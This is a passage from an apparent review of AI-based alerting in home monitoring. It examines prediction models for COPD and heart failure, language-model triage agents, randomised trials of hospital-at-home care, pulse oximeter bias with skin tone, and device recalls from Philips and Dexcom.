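The researchers tested the models with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the windows into ten groups of about 16, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The paper does not mention keeping all of a patient's windows in the same group. If one patient's windows were in both the training and the test data, a model could score well partly by recognising the patient. The researchers also tried many settings for each model and reported the best without checking them on a separate set of patients.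 This favours settings that happened to suit these 157 windows.

A study with a stricter design is under way for COPD. In *Development of an artificial intelligence prediction model for moderate-to-severe COPD exacerbations*, Vásquez-Andrade, Alcaraz-Serrano and colleagues (2026) plan to follow 150 people from hospitals in Spain, Italy and Germany, and to test the model on data from hospitals that were not used to train it. A model that has only learned patterns specific to one hospital's patients or practices should then do badly.

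### What the Catalan model could and could not use

Logistic regression flagged 94% of the windows before a decompensation (a recall of 0.94), but its accuracy was only 0.60. The random forest had a recall of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.66. Berbel Casado and colleagues tuned the models for recall because they considered a missed decompensation worse than a false alert. But a model that flagged every window would have a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of about 0.50, so the logistic regression was not far from flagging everything.

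The researchers applied SHAP to the random forest to find out which signals mattered. SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the separate measurements. Longer use and higher compliance in the last week raised the predicted risk of decompensation, as did more mask leak. This is plausible, because a breathless patient may keep the mask on for longer, and a poorly fitting mask then leaks more. Lower compliance three and four weeks before the event also raised the predicted risk, but so did higher compliance five weeks before it. These changes in direction could easily be due to chance, because there were so few windows.

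The signal from longer use would also be missing in the most dependent patients, because they already need the ventilator day and night and cannot use it for more hours when they get worse.

The reports did not include breathing rate, although ventilators commonly monitor it. The model also had no information on other illnesses or on vital signs such as heart rate. More data may be available, since *Update in Noninvasive Home Mechanical Ventilation* describes newer devices that continuously store many technical measurements, including the volume of each breath. It is less clear which measurements would help. According to *Breathing at a Distance*, a 2026 review, the European Respiratory Society could not recommend any particular measurements for remote monitoring of home ventilation.

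### Why balanced test data flatter a model

The paper does not give the specificity (here, the share of comparison windows left unflagged), but it can be estimated from accuracy and recall. When the two kinds of window are equally common, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. For the logistic regression, 0.60 = (0.94 + specificity)/2, so specificity is about 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.54 for the random forest. These figures are approximate because 157 windows cannot split evenly. The logistic regression's reported precision (positive predictive value) of 0.58 suggests slightly more windows before events than comparison windows, which would put its specificity nearer 0.20.

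A precision of 0.58 seems to mean that more than half of the alerts would be right. That holds only if about half of all windows precede a decompensation, and in a real service nearly all of them precede nothing. Suppose that 2 in 100 do. This figure is an assumption, since Berbel Casado and colleagues do not report the real share. The positive predictive value of the logistic regression would then be

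(0.94 × 0.02) / (0.94 × 0.02 + 0.74 × 0.98) = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The table shows what this means for 1,000 windows, 20 of which precede a decompensation.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every window | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Logistic regression | 19 | 725 | 2.5% |
| Random forest | 16 | 451 | 3.3% |

An alert from the logistic regression would raise a patient's probability of decompensation from 2% to 2.5%, too small a change to justify a phone call. The absence of an alert would be more informative, because only about 1 in 200 unflagged windows would precede an event. But that estimate depends on about five missed windows in the study, far too few for a clinic to rely on. The random forest would need a specificity of about 94%, instead of 54%, for one in five of its alerts to be right at the same recall.

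Balancing the training data is reasonable because a model needs enough examples of deterioration to learn from, but balancing the test data too is a problem. *Short-term prediction of COPD exacerbations based on wearable vital sign monitoring* (Tilquin, Le Liepvre and colleagues, 2026) tested a score on data with a much more realistic proportion of deteriorations. The 220 French patients wore a wristband at home for up to six months. The score measures how far heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation have moved from the patient's own recent average. Like the Boston machine-learning alarm, it does not learn from labelled deteriorations.

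The researchers compared 42 ten-day periods before a COPD flare-up with 2,536 control periods, so 1.6% of the periods preceded a flare-up. The 2% assumed for the Catalan patients therefore seems reasonable, although the patients and events differ. The score had an AUC of 0.88 and gave an alert before 31 of the 42 flare-ups, on average 4.4 days ahead. It also produced 380 false alerts, so only 31 of its 411 alerts (7.5%) preceded a flare-up.

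The alert may still be useful. Tilquin and colleagues chose the cut-off to allow about six alerts per patient per year, and a nurse could probably manage that many calls. Some of the false alerts may have been real flare-ups that nobody recorded, since in 61% of those periods the patient met at least two of the vital-sign criteria in an expert definition of a flare-up. Several of the researchers work for the wristband's manufacturer, so an independent test would be valuable.

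Test data can also contain too many events even when it has not been balanced. *AI-based prediction of worsening heart failure from low-resolution telemonitoring data* (Aerts, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 51,030 windows of heart rate and blood pressure readings from 276 Swedish patients. Only 41 of the windows came just before a hospital admission for heart failure, so a test group made up of a random tenth of the patients might have included no events. The researchers therefore reshuffled the split until the test group had at least four patients with an event.

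The model, TRACER, flagged 66.7% of the test windows that preceded an admission, with a specificity of 92.1%, and about one in 21 alerts was correct. These figures imply that about 0.6% of the test windows preceded an admission, compared with 0.08% in the full dataset. At the lower rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about one in 148 alerts would be correct. The reshuffling makes much less difference to the number of false alerts, which was 2.5 per patient per month. For a service with 30 patients, that is two or three a day, a modest workload even though almost every alert would be wrong.

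### Language models that triage readings

A nurse who receives an alert typically opens the patient's record to see whether the reading is unusual for that person. Developers now use language models for this step. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a language-model agent that looks up medications, diagnoses, earlier readings and clinical notes before sorting a reading into one of four levels, from "emergency" to "not an issue". AnsibleHealth, which runs the service, funded the study.

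The test used 500 readings that 340 chronically ill people had taken at home over one day. Three clinicians from a panel of six graded each reading, and the majority view served as the correct answer. The researchers excluded 33 readings that had no majority. Of the remaining 467, the clinicians judged that 104 needed action within a day. The table compares Sentinel with fixed thresholds and with limits that adapted to each patient's last 30 days.

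| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings needing action that it flagged (of 104) | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| Other readings that it flagged (of 363) | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 41% | 46% |

Compared with fixed thresholds, Sentinel avoided 96 needless alerts but missed 10 useful ones. The adaptive limits missed most of the readings that needed action because values that had been bad for weeks counted as normal. Sentinel also correctly classified 23 of the 24 emergencies.

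The high proportion of readings that needed action (22%) raised Sentinel's positive predictive value. If only 5% had needed action, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a value of about 25%. The 33 excluded readings were the ones on which clinicians disagreed most. Sentinel flagged 22 of them, so a service would get more debatable alerts than the table suggests.

The larger uncertainty is whether the clinicians were right. Any two of them chose the same level for only about 60% of readings, and the study did not check what happened to the patients. Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel found 97.5% of emergencies when they compared it with pairs of clinicians, while individual clinicians found 60% overall. But the clinicians worked from prepared summaries, and most of them typically spent less than half a minute on a reading. Two doctors later reviewed the 17 cases in which Sentinel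 rated a reading at least two levels above the majority, and eventually agreed that none was a clear overreaction. However, they had read Sentinel's reasoning first, which may have persuaded them.

Each reading cost $0.34 and took about a minute and a half. At the Boston rates, 30 patients would trigger 95 threshold alarms a day, which would cost about $32 to check. Such a system would be too slow to be the first response to a disconnected ventilator.

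Some systems marketed as "agents" do not use a language model to make the decision. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a filter for home-monitoring alerts that has six specialist agents for problems such as displaced probes and COPD. In the tested version, all six followed fixed rules. The filter suppressed 82 of 98 artificial false alerts. The test included only false alerts, so a filter that suppressed everything would have scored 100%, and the test cannot show whether this one would let an alert about a real emergency through.

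The most detailed evidence on continuous monitoring by language models comes from intensive care. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, a system that reassesses a patient every hour. Several language-model agents share a memory of the patient's course, the monitoring plan and earlier alerts. A separate rule-based component holds back repeat alerts about a problem unless the problem gets worse or returns.

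The researchers replayed the records of 100 intensive care stays hour by hour, so the system had access only to what staff had recorded by then. The task was to predict 61 interventions, such as starting invasive ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure. A single agent using GPT-5.5 predicted 54.1% of them. ICUGuardian, using Qwen3.5, predicted 78.7% with 43.9% fewer alerts. A single agent using Qwen3.5 predicted 41.0% and sent more than three times as many alerts as ICUGuardian, so the improvement came from ICUGuardian's memory and alert rules, not from a stronger language model.

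195 of ICUGuardian's 271 intervention alerts (72%) had no matching intervention that it could have predicted. Some of these alerts may still have been reasonable. For 128 of them, the patient never received the treatment during the recorded stay, but in 83 of those cases a relevant measurement was abnormal at the time. The researchers selected stays with more events than usual, so the share of unmatched alerts would probably be higher among ordinary intensive care patients.

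### From the hospital to the home

A model can become less accurate when it is used in a setting where the patients, measurements or events differ from those in its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. ICUGuardian would face all three differences in a home. Yang and colleagues illustrate its alerts with blood pressure, oxygen saturation and two blood tests, one for anaemia and one for kidney function. Intensive care units repeat blood tests often, but at home someone has to visit to take the blood. Most of the treatments ICUGuardian anticipates would also require a transfer to hospital, so the useful prediction at home would be which patients need to be moved and how soon.

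Its memory and its rule against repeated alerts could still be useful at home, but they need to be tested on home data to see whether they work as well with few vital signs and long gaps between measurements.

Even models designed for the home can do worse in use than on stored data. In *Remote Patient Monitoring and Machine Learning in Acute Exacerbations*, Glyde, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a study in which simple algorithms that counted COPD symptoms had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.58 on stored data but did no better than chance under real-world conditions. Machine learning reached an AUC of 0.74 in the same study.

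A hospital that wants to use a model developed elsewhere can run it silently for a few months, with nobody acting on its alerts, and count how many alerts correspond to real events among its own patients. The silent run also shows how often such events occur there.

### When the sensor comes off

Studies often leave out patients with incomplete data. Tilquin and colleagues excluded 12 flare-ups because the wristband had recorded fewer than 60 measurements in the ten days before them. In practice, a patient who isn't wearing the band is unlikely to get an alert. If the score had missed all 12, it would have caught 31 of 54 flare-ups, or 57% instead of the reported 74%.

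Software can fill short gaps by estimating the missing values from those around them, as the wristband score does. This works best when gaps occur at random. If a gap begins because the patient feels too ill to put the sensor back on, the earlier readings were taken when the patient was better, so an estimate based on them will make the patient look healthier than they are.

Patients also skip some measurements more than others. The Swedish patients recorded their weight so irregularly that Aerts and colleagues left it out of TRACER, although sudden weight gain is a classic sign of fluid retention in heart failure. When they added weight back in, the model detected substantially fewer of the windows before an admission. TRACER also discards any window with fewer than ten measurements in three weeks, so a patient who stops measuring eventually gets no prediction. A dashboard should not display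 a missing prediction as low risk.

A displaced sensor is harder to handle than a missing one because it still produces readings. In the *Veritas-RPM* simulation, the filter suppressed all 23 false alerts that came from a probe problem alone, but none of the three in which the patient also had a relevant medical condition. Sending those three to a nurse was arguably the safer mistake, since a loose probe does not rule out a real fall in oxygen.

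### Skin colour and other differences between patients

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation from the light that passes through a finger, and skin pigment affects the estimate. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, 2026) tested five fingertip models that the NHS had supplied to people at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared the readings with blood samples from 903 patients in English intensive care units, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

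On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. Even a small difference can matter because alerts depend on whether a reading crosses a limit. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below. When the blood sample showed a saturation of 92% or less, the oximeter still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements in patients with darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% in patients with lighter skin.

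As skin got darker, the oximeters gave fewer false alarms but missed more cases of low oxygen. A service that counted only false alarms would therefore wrongly conclude that its oximeters worked better for patients with darker skin. The choice of device also matters a great deal, because the worst one missed more cases in patients with lighter skin than the best one did in patients with darker skin.

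The error in these readings carries over to software that uses them. All five devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so a real fall looks smaller than it is. Comparing patients with their own baseline does not correct this, because it only cancels out an error that stays constant. The size of the error at home is also uncertain, because Martin and colleagues tested home devices on ventilated patients in hospital, who move much less than patients at home.

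Models can also be less accurate for some patients than for others. Tilquin and colleagues warn that their score may miss flare-ups in patients with a slow or irregular heartbeat, because it is designed to detect a rising heart rate. Kim and colleagues did not examine whether Sentinel's accuracy varied with age, sex or race.

Small studies can rarely answer such questions. A group that made up a tenth of the French COPD patients would have had about four of the 42 flare-ups. If the score detected two of those four, its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

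## Trials of monitoring at home

Researchers need randomised trials to find out whether alerts help patients. These trials assign monitoring by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

Most trials of acute care at home compare the whole hospital-at-home package with care in hospital. Fewer give both groups the same basic care and add remote monitoring for one. To test whether AI alerts are better than simpler ones, a trial would have to give both groups the same sensors and nurses and change only the alerts. None of the trials discussed here did that in patients' homes.

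### Home care or a hospital bed

*Hospital-Level Care at Home for Acutely Ill Adults* (Levine, Ouchi and colleagues, 2020) reports an early American trial in Boston that randomly assigned 91 adults who needed admission, 43 to care at home and 48 to a ward. According to a summary by the physician Nagaraj, 7% of the home group (about 3 patients) and 23% of the ward group (about 11) were readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Safety events were also less common at home, at 9% (about 4) against 15% (about 7). *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* reports that direct costs were 38% lower for home care. The trial was far too small to show whether home care changes the risk of death.

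Levine, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital-Level Care at Home for Adults Living in Rural Settings*, tested the model in rural parts of Illinois, Kentucky and Alberta, where help is further away. The trial had 161 patients, and a quarter of those in the home group lived alone. Readmissions were again lower at home, at 8 of 79 patients (10.1%) against 14 of 82 (17.1%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from about 17 percentage points fewer readmissions at home to 4 points more. A trial would need about 750 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The researchers sized the trial to detect a large cost saving, and they found no significant difference in cost either. Safety events were comparable in the two groups, according to the medical reference service Epocrates.

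Patients in the home group went home after an average of 4.2 days of a 6.7-day stay, so the trial mainly tested the last two and a half days of care. Levine and colleagues found that patients who went home sooner did better on nearly all outcomes. This is weak evidence for earlier transfer, because patients who can leave after a day are probably less ill than those who need four.

Malhis, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual healthcare compared to hospital care for acute and post‐acute illness*, reviewed 40 trials with 9,749 patients. They found no significant difference in readmissions, or in deaths at any point from one month to a year, and concluded that home care is no less safe for selected adults. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the estimates for deaths are imprecise. The odds of death with home care, divided by the odds in hospital, ranged from 0.82 to 1.11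 at different times. The confidence intervals extended as far as 0.54 and 1.43, so for at least one of these times the trials cannot rule out a 43% rise in the odds of death.

The trials in the review also tested quite different things. About a fifth of the patients came from one Toronto trial of a virtual ward for people already discharged from hospital, so it tested extra follow-up rather than a substitute for a hospital bed. A British trial of 1,055 older people found more readmissions after home care at one month, but not at six months, and fewer moves into residential care. Malhis and colleagues included a trial only if staff visited the home at least once. The trials' results therefore support home care that includes visits, but offer little support for replacing visits with sensors.

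Studies without randomisation produce more dramatic results for deaths, though not for readmissions.

| Readmitted within 30 days | Design | Home | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 91 patients | Randomised | 7% | 23% |
| Rural sites, 161 patients | Randomised | 10.1% | 17.1% |
| American hospitals, 15,871 admissions | Matched records | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| National programme, 6,670 patients | Compared records | 13% | 16% |

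The American figures come from *Outcomes Associated With Hospital at Home vs Traditional Inpatient Stay*, in which 0.4% of home patients died during their stay, compared with 3.6% of matched hospital patients. After adjustment, the odds of death were 91% lower at home. Care at home is very unlikely to reduce deaths that much across so many illnesses, and the randomised trials found no reduction close to that size. Doctors probably choose patients for home care partly because they expect them to survive, for reasons that the matching did not capture.

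Deaths in the national programme also point to selection. *Lessons from a large national "hospital at home" program* compared 3,335 home patients with 3,335 hospital patients and found that 5.8% of the home patients and 9.1% of the hospital patients died within 30 days. Of those still alive, another 4.7% and 7.8% died by day 90. The relative gap was as large in the second and third months, when most home stays had probably ended, as in the first, which suggests that the hospital patients were sicker from the start.

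Transfer from home back to hospital is a particularly relevant outcome for alert software, because a good alert should make a necessary transfer happen sooner. Malhis and colleagues did not pool data on transfers, but their review includes a small Italian trial of people with neuromuscular disease and a severe chest infection. Eight of the 26 patients treated at home with continuous mask ventilation, help with coughing and regular visits had to go into hospital. In the American matched study, home patients had 61% lower odds of escalation to intensive care, though selection could explain much of that too. A low transfer rate is also ambiguous, since it can mean that patients stayed well or that nobody noticed them getting worse.

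In another Boston trial, *Remote vs In-home Physician Visits for Hospital-Level Care at Home*, all patients had hospital-at-home and were randomly assigned to see the doctor remotely or in person. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* reports that remote visits were no worse for adverse events, but that about 20% of patients needed a doctor in person at some point. The patients all lived within five miles of the hospital, and a rural service would find it much harder to send a doctor at short notice.

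### Adding monitoring to the same care

Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision*, randomised 342 people with COVID-19 isolating at home in Valladolid, Spain. Both groups received scheduled phone calls from their health centre and used an app that asked about symptoms three times a day. The monitored group also wore a smartwatch that measured pulse, breathing rate and temperature around the clock, and put on a pulse oximeter three times a day when the app prompted them.

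No one in either group who completed the trial developed pneumonia, was admitted to hospital or died. Most were vaccinated, and only nine of the 247 were over 65. The trial therefore could not test whether monitoring detects deterioration sooner, but it does show how many alerts a system can generate for people who stay well.

The 103 monitored patients who completed the trial generated 60,618 device alerts. The system classed 57,657 of them (95%) as technological and closed them without notifying staff. The other 2,961 were medical alerts, of which 405 were severe. If monitoring lasted ten days, as the scheduled phone calls did, the devices produced about 59 alerts per patient per day, and staff had to deal with about three of them. At that rate, staff monitoring 30 patients would have to deal with about 86 alerts a day, close to the 95 threshold alarms a day calculated from the Boston alarm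 records.

Some of the technological alerts came from faulty measurements, but others ended when the patient answered a question on the phone, for example by confirming that they were exercising. The paper does not report the two separately, so some of the work may have moved from the nurse to the patient.

Relying on the patient's answer is riskier when an alert is severe. The system passed a severe alert to the emergency service only if the patient confirmed it, which an unconscious patient cannot do. Patients confirmed five of the 405 severe alerts, and each time the emergency service phoned and decided that no further care was necessary. Primary care staff checked the other 400 on a dashboard and phoned the patient in 67% of cases (about 268).

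Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues conclude that no false alert led to an unnecessary escalation, although none of the five escalations led to further care. Sigvardt and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that software can reduce the alert burden and keep patients safe. The trial provides no evidence on safety, because no patient deteriorated, so there were no important alerts that the filter could have wrongly removed.

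The trial also provides only weak evidence about workload. Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues write that the system did not overload staff, but they counted alerts and calls and did not measure staff time. The 268 calls amount to 2.6 per monitored patient. If each call took ten minutes, including checking the record, staff would have spent 26 minutes per patient on severe alerts alone, none of which needed treatment.

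Many patients were never monitored. Of the 170 people assigned to the devices, 67 did not complete the trial, mainly because the courier service could not deliver to their homes, compared with 28 of 172 in the other group. In a five-day hospital-at-home stay, a two-day delivery delay leaves the patient without sensors when they are probably most ill.

Earlier COVID-19 trials had also found little benefit. At the University of Pennsylvania, adding a home pulse oximeter to follow-up by text message did not increase the days patients spent alive and out of hospital. *Remote Patient Monitoring at Home in Patients With COVID-19* describes two small trials with people who had been in hospital. In one, with 62 patients, remote care allowed people to leave hospital 1.6 days sooner, but they remained under the hospital's responsibility for 4.1 days longer overall. The gain in hospital-free days was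 not significant, and the service had to provide nearly six extra days of care at home.

The other trial, with 150 patients, found fewer returns to the emergency department among monitored patients (0% against 7.9%) when the researchers left out people who had not followed the protocol. The difference disappeared when they compared all patients in their randomised groups. That comparison is more reliable because people who keep up with monitoring may be healthier or better organised than those who give up.

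### Remote support for home ventilation

*Clinical and economic effectiveness of telehealth in home mechanical ventilation* (Filser, Münchenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies, nine of them randomised, with 1,458 participants. All but one study included only people who used a mask. The review's only randomised evidence on invasive ventilation comes from part of a 2009 Italian trial.

Four of the trials tested whether people could start using a ventilator at home, with remote support, instead of in hospital. Three of these measured both cost and carbon dioxide in the blood, which rises when ventilation is inadequate. Carbon dioxide levels were similar in the home and hospital groups, and starting at home saved about €3,200 to €4,800 per patient. The savings come mainly from avoiding a hospital stay, so they do not show that alerts save money. For patients who had started in hospital,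 remote follow-up had varying effects on cost, and in a Chinese trial it added €248 per patient.

The French eVENT trial is closer to a test of alerts. It randomised 53 people who had recently started mask ventilation at home to usual follow-up or to daily telemonitoring with education. The system sent an alert if a patient used the ventilator too little, the mask leaked heavily, or the breathing rate or hours of use changed. After six months, the telemonitored patients had less carbon dioxide in their arterial blood during the day (41.7 mmHg, against 46.2 mmHg with usual follow-up). Filser and colleagues report this as the only significant improvement in carbon dioxide among the studies they reviewed, and *Breathing at a Distance* describes the trial as showing that remote support made ventilation more effective.

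The result is less convincing because daytime carbon dioxide was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome was the average overnight level, and the difference in that was small enough to be due to chance (42.1 against 43.9 mmHg). Eleven of the 53 patients had no daytime blood result, and most of those eleven were in the usual-care group. Education may also have caused part of any benefit. Air Liquide Santé International's *Study Evaluating Telemonitoring and Experimentation in Telemedicine* (2020), the trial's registry entry, lists the company as sponsor, and the Air Liquide group sells home-ventilation services.

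*European Respiratory Society clinical practice guideline on telemedicine in home mechanical ventilation* (Duiverman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) recommends telemedicine for starting home ventilation in people with neuromuscular disease or COPD, and for following up patients afterwards. It makes no recommendation about using telemedicine to start ventilation in people with obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a combination of obesity, high carbon dioxide and disturbed breathing in sleep. All the recommendations are conditional, so clinicians may reasonably choose differently with individual patients. The panel had low confidence in the evidence and relied mainly on theoretical benefits and patients' preferences.

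The panel made no recommendation on which measurements to monitor. The public version, the European Lung Foundation's *The use of telemedicine in home mechanical ventilation*, describes a related choice between using only the ventilator's data and adding symptoms, sleep quality and other measurements. Wider monitoring might predict flare-ups and prevent hospital visits but might also burden patients and their families, and the panel found too few studies to decide. A manufacturer can therefore cite the guideline to support remote follow-up, but not to support an alert for any particular reading.

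### Who responds, and how fast

Differences in staffing may explain some of the mixed results. Filser and colleagues observe that continuous support tended to reduce flare-ups and hospital admissions, while lighter telemonitoring was mostly as good as usual care. In the 2009 Italian trial of 220 patients, nurses provided continuous remote support and followed oximeter readings. Patients who received this support had significantly fewer hospital admissions, and fewer of them died (18% against 23%), though the difference in deaths was not significant. The evidence for continuous support comes from only two studies with the same first author, one of them a retrospective analysis of 37 patients, so the staffing explanation still needs testing.

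*Breathing at a Distance* describes two trials of home monitoring for COPD. COMET, at 33 European centres, added a weekly symptom questionnaire and a case manager to usual care, but did not significantly reduce unplanned days in hospital. A flare-up that develops over four or five days can put a patient in hospital between two questionnaires. An Italian telemonitoring trial also found no significant benefit. The review points out that usual care there was already well established, which would leave less for monitoring to improve.

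In heart failure, researchers have tested remote monitoring through implanted defibrillators, which patients cannot forget to wear. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* pooled eight trials with 6,329 patients and found no significant difference in deaths. The risk of death with remote monitoring was 0.90 times the risk with office visits (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.10).

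One trial of such devices, IN-TIME, did find a benefit. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* calls it the only positive trial of its kind. Among its 664 patients, those who were monitored did better on a combined measure of death, hospital admission and worsening heart failure. A central unit made sure that clinics knew about important events, and doctors who decided to contact a patient used a standard telephone interview. The unit forwarded an average of four messages per patient per year, few enough for a clinic to follow up properly, whereas the staff in Valladolid had 29 medical alerts per patient during a short isolation at home. However, IN-TIME compared the whole programme with standard care, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the central unit.

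*The MOnitoring Resynchronization dEvices and CARdiac patiEnts (MORE-CARE) Randomized Controlled Trial* found that, among its first 154 patients, the median time from a device-detected event to a clinical decision was 2 days with automatic alerts and 29 days without them. Patients with alerts also made fewer hospital visits (2.0 a year compared with 3.2). Two days may be fast enough when fluid builds up over weeks, but it could be half of a hospital-at-home stay.

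### AI alerts against simpler alerts

The Valladolid system used fixed limits, such as an oxygen saturation below 92% for a severe alert, and added automatic filtering. The comparison group had no wearable sensors. Even if the monitored patients had done better, the trial could not have shown whether the sensors, the calls or the filter was responsible.

*Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on two surgical wards in London that comes closer to isolating the effect of alerts. All 200 patients wear a continuous monitor, but staff see the readings and hear the alarms for only half of them. The other half rely on the usual checks every four to six hours. Because everyone wears the sensor, the researchers can measure how long staff took to respond after any patient's readings first crossed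 a limit. The average in a pilot study was 154 minutes, and the trial has enough patients to detect a fall to about 60. Recruitment ended in December 2025.

The main outcome is biased towards the group with alarms because it counts a nurse's acknowledgement of an alarm as a response, and the other group has no alarms to acknowledge. Patients with alarms could therefore appear to get a faster response even if their treatment started no sooner, so the trial's separate figures on time to treatment will be more informative. The alarms use ordinary thresholds with short delays, and the trial compares them with no alarms, so it does not test AI against simpler rules. Some of the researchers work for GE HealthCare, which makes the monitor.

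Syan and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of earlier ward trials, in which continuous monitoring did not significantly reduce deaths, major complications or transfers to higher-level care.

Researchers could adapt the London design to compare two kinds of alert at home. The software would apply both sets of rules to every patient's readings but send the nurse alerts from only one set, chosen at random. Every patient would still be monitored, and researchers could use the hidden alerts to see what the other rules would have caught.

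Such a trial would have to be large to detect a difference in serious events. If better alerts cut the share of patients with a serious event from 10% to 7%, the trial would need about 2,700 patients for an 80% chance of a significant result. The hospitals in the American matched study averaged 96 home admissions each over two years. At that rate, 28 hospitals would have to enrol every home patient for two years.

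A trial could measure staff time with far fewer patients, because every patient takes up some of it. Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues counted calls but did not time them, and the cost totals in the rural trial combined pay for nurses and other staff with supplies, drugs and tests. A manager cannot work out from either how many home patients one nurse can safely watch overnight.

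## Incident reports and recalls

Trials are too small to reveal rare failures. If a fault seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the rural American trial, with 79 home patients, would have had only about an 8% chance of including a single case. Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from recalls, staff incident reports and coroners' investigations, which show how monitoring fails but are a poor guide to how often it does.

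### Two years of missing heart-rhythm alerts

Doctors use mobile cardiac telemetry to look for heart-rhythm problems that come and go. The patient wears a patch at home that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. In the American service run by Philips and its subsidiary Braemar, software called the Monitoring Service Application picks out possible events from the recordings. A cardiology technician reviews these, and the service notifies the doctor of any that meet set criteria.

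According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events that the application received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included episodes that the algorithm had identified as atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke), ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be fatal) or serious heart block. Doctors were therefore not told about some events that met the criteria for notifying them.

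The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the fault to a step called Secondary Analysis, which somebody had disabled. The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", while Philips (2025) called it a "software configuration issue". The person who disabled the step probably worked for the service, because the recall record lists one copy of the software for all customers, although "use error" could suggest that a patient wore the patch wrongly or a doctor misread a report. The recorded cause does not determine who is legally liable, and the FDA can still change it while the recall is open.

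Philips found the fault through its own surveillance and wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended. For a patient monitored in July 2022, the delay was 29 months. Doctors then had to log on to a website, look through a list of their patients and choose whether Philips should reprocess the recordings of all, some or none of them. Philips reported any urgent events this revealed in a summary report on the website, not through the normal notification channels. It also left it to doctors to tell patients, so a patient whose doctor overlooked the letter might never find out.

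The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two deaths related to the fault. Its recall record gives a quantity of about 130,000. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* treats this as the number of patches distributed. These figures do not give the risk of injury, because the notices do not state how many patients had a missed event, and some injuries probably went unreported.

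It is also uncertain how many of the reported injuries the fault caused. People wear these patches because a doctor suspects a heart problem, so some would have had a stroke or died anyway. To attribute an injury to the fault, an investigator would have to show that the service failed to report an event, that the doctor would have acted on it, and that treatment would have prevented the injury.

### Why a silent failure can last

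The Philips service kept sending reports, but some events were missing from them. Many people who wear such a patch have no serious arrhythmia, so a report without one is no surprise. If another test later found an arrhythmia, the doctor could assume that it had not occurred while the patient was wearing the patch. The recall record lists 41,282 customers, which works out to about three patches per customer over two years. That is far too few for any practice to notice a fall in the number of events, and only the company could see the total across all customers.

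Reducing the number of alerts makes it harder to notice when a monitoring system has stopped sending them. At the rates in the Boston alarm records, threshold alarms would fire 95 times a day for 30 patients, so a day without any would almost certainly mean that something had broken. An alarm based on NEWS would fire fewer than four times a day. If those alarms came independently of each other, a working system would have a day without any about once every five weeks. At four messages per patient per year, as in the IN-TIME heart failure trial, there would be a 10% chance of no messages from 30 patients in a given week. A fault that removes only some alerts would be even harder to notice.

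A monitoring service can look for such faults before they harm anyone. It can count the events entering and leaving each step and investigate any mismatch. It can also feed in a recording of a known arrhythmia every day and check that the alert arrives. Neither check needs AI. A daily test could probably have exposed the Philips fault within days if the test recordings had included the kinds of event that were going missing.

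### Late, false and silent alarms

Dexcom makes continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. The monitors send readings to a phone or a hand-held receiver. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* concerns receivers whose speaker could fail. In its record of the recall, the FDA attributes the fault to defective foam or an assembly error, which could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board. Glucose readings remained accurate, and the receiver still vibrated and showed a warning on its screen, but a sleeping person might not notice either signal. Dexcom (2025) warned that a speaker could fail at any time, even after recently passing a test. Regular tests can therefore reveal a broken speaker sooner, but cannot guarantee that the next alarm will sound.

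Fierce Biotech's *Dexcom replaces hand-held CGM receivers after missed audio alerts* reports 56 injuries, including seizures and loss of consciousness. Dexcom had confirmed 112 complaints by May 2025 and told MedTech Dive that the reported rate was 0.015% of the affected receivers it had distributed, which implies about 750,000 receivers. Few recalls come with a denominator like this, but the rate is still a minimum because it excludes users who did not complain or never realised that an alarm had failed.

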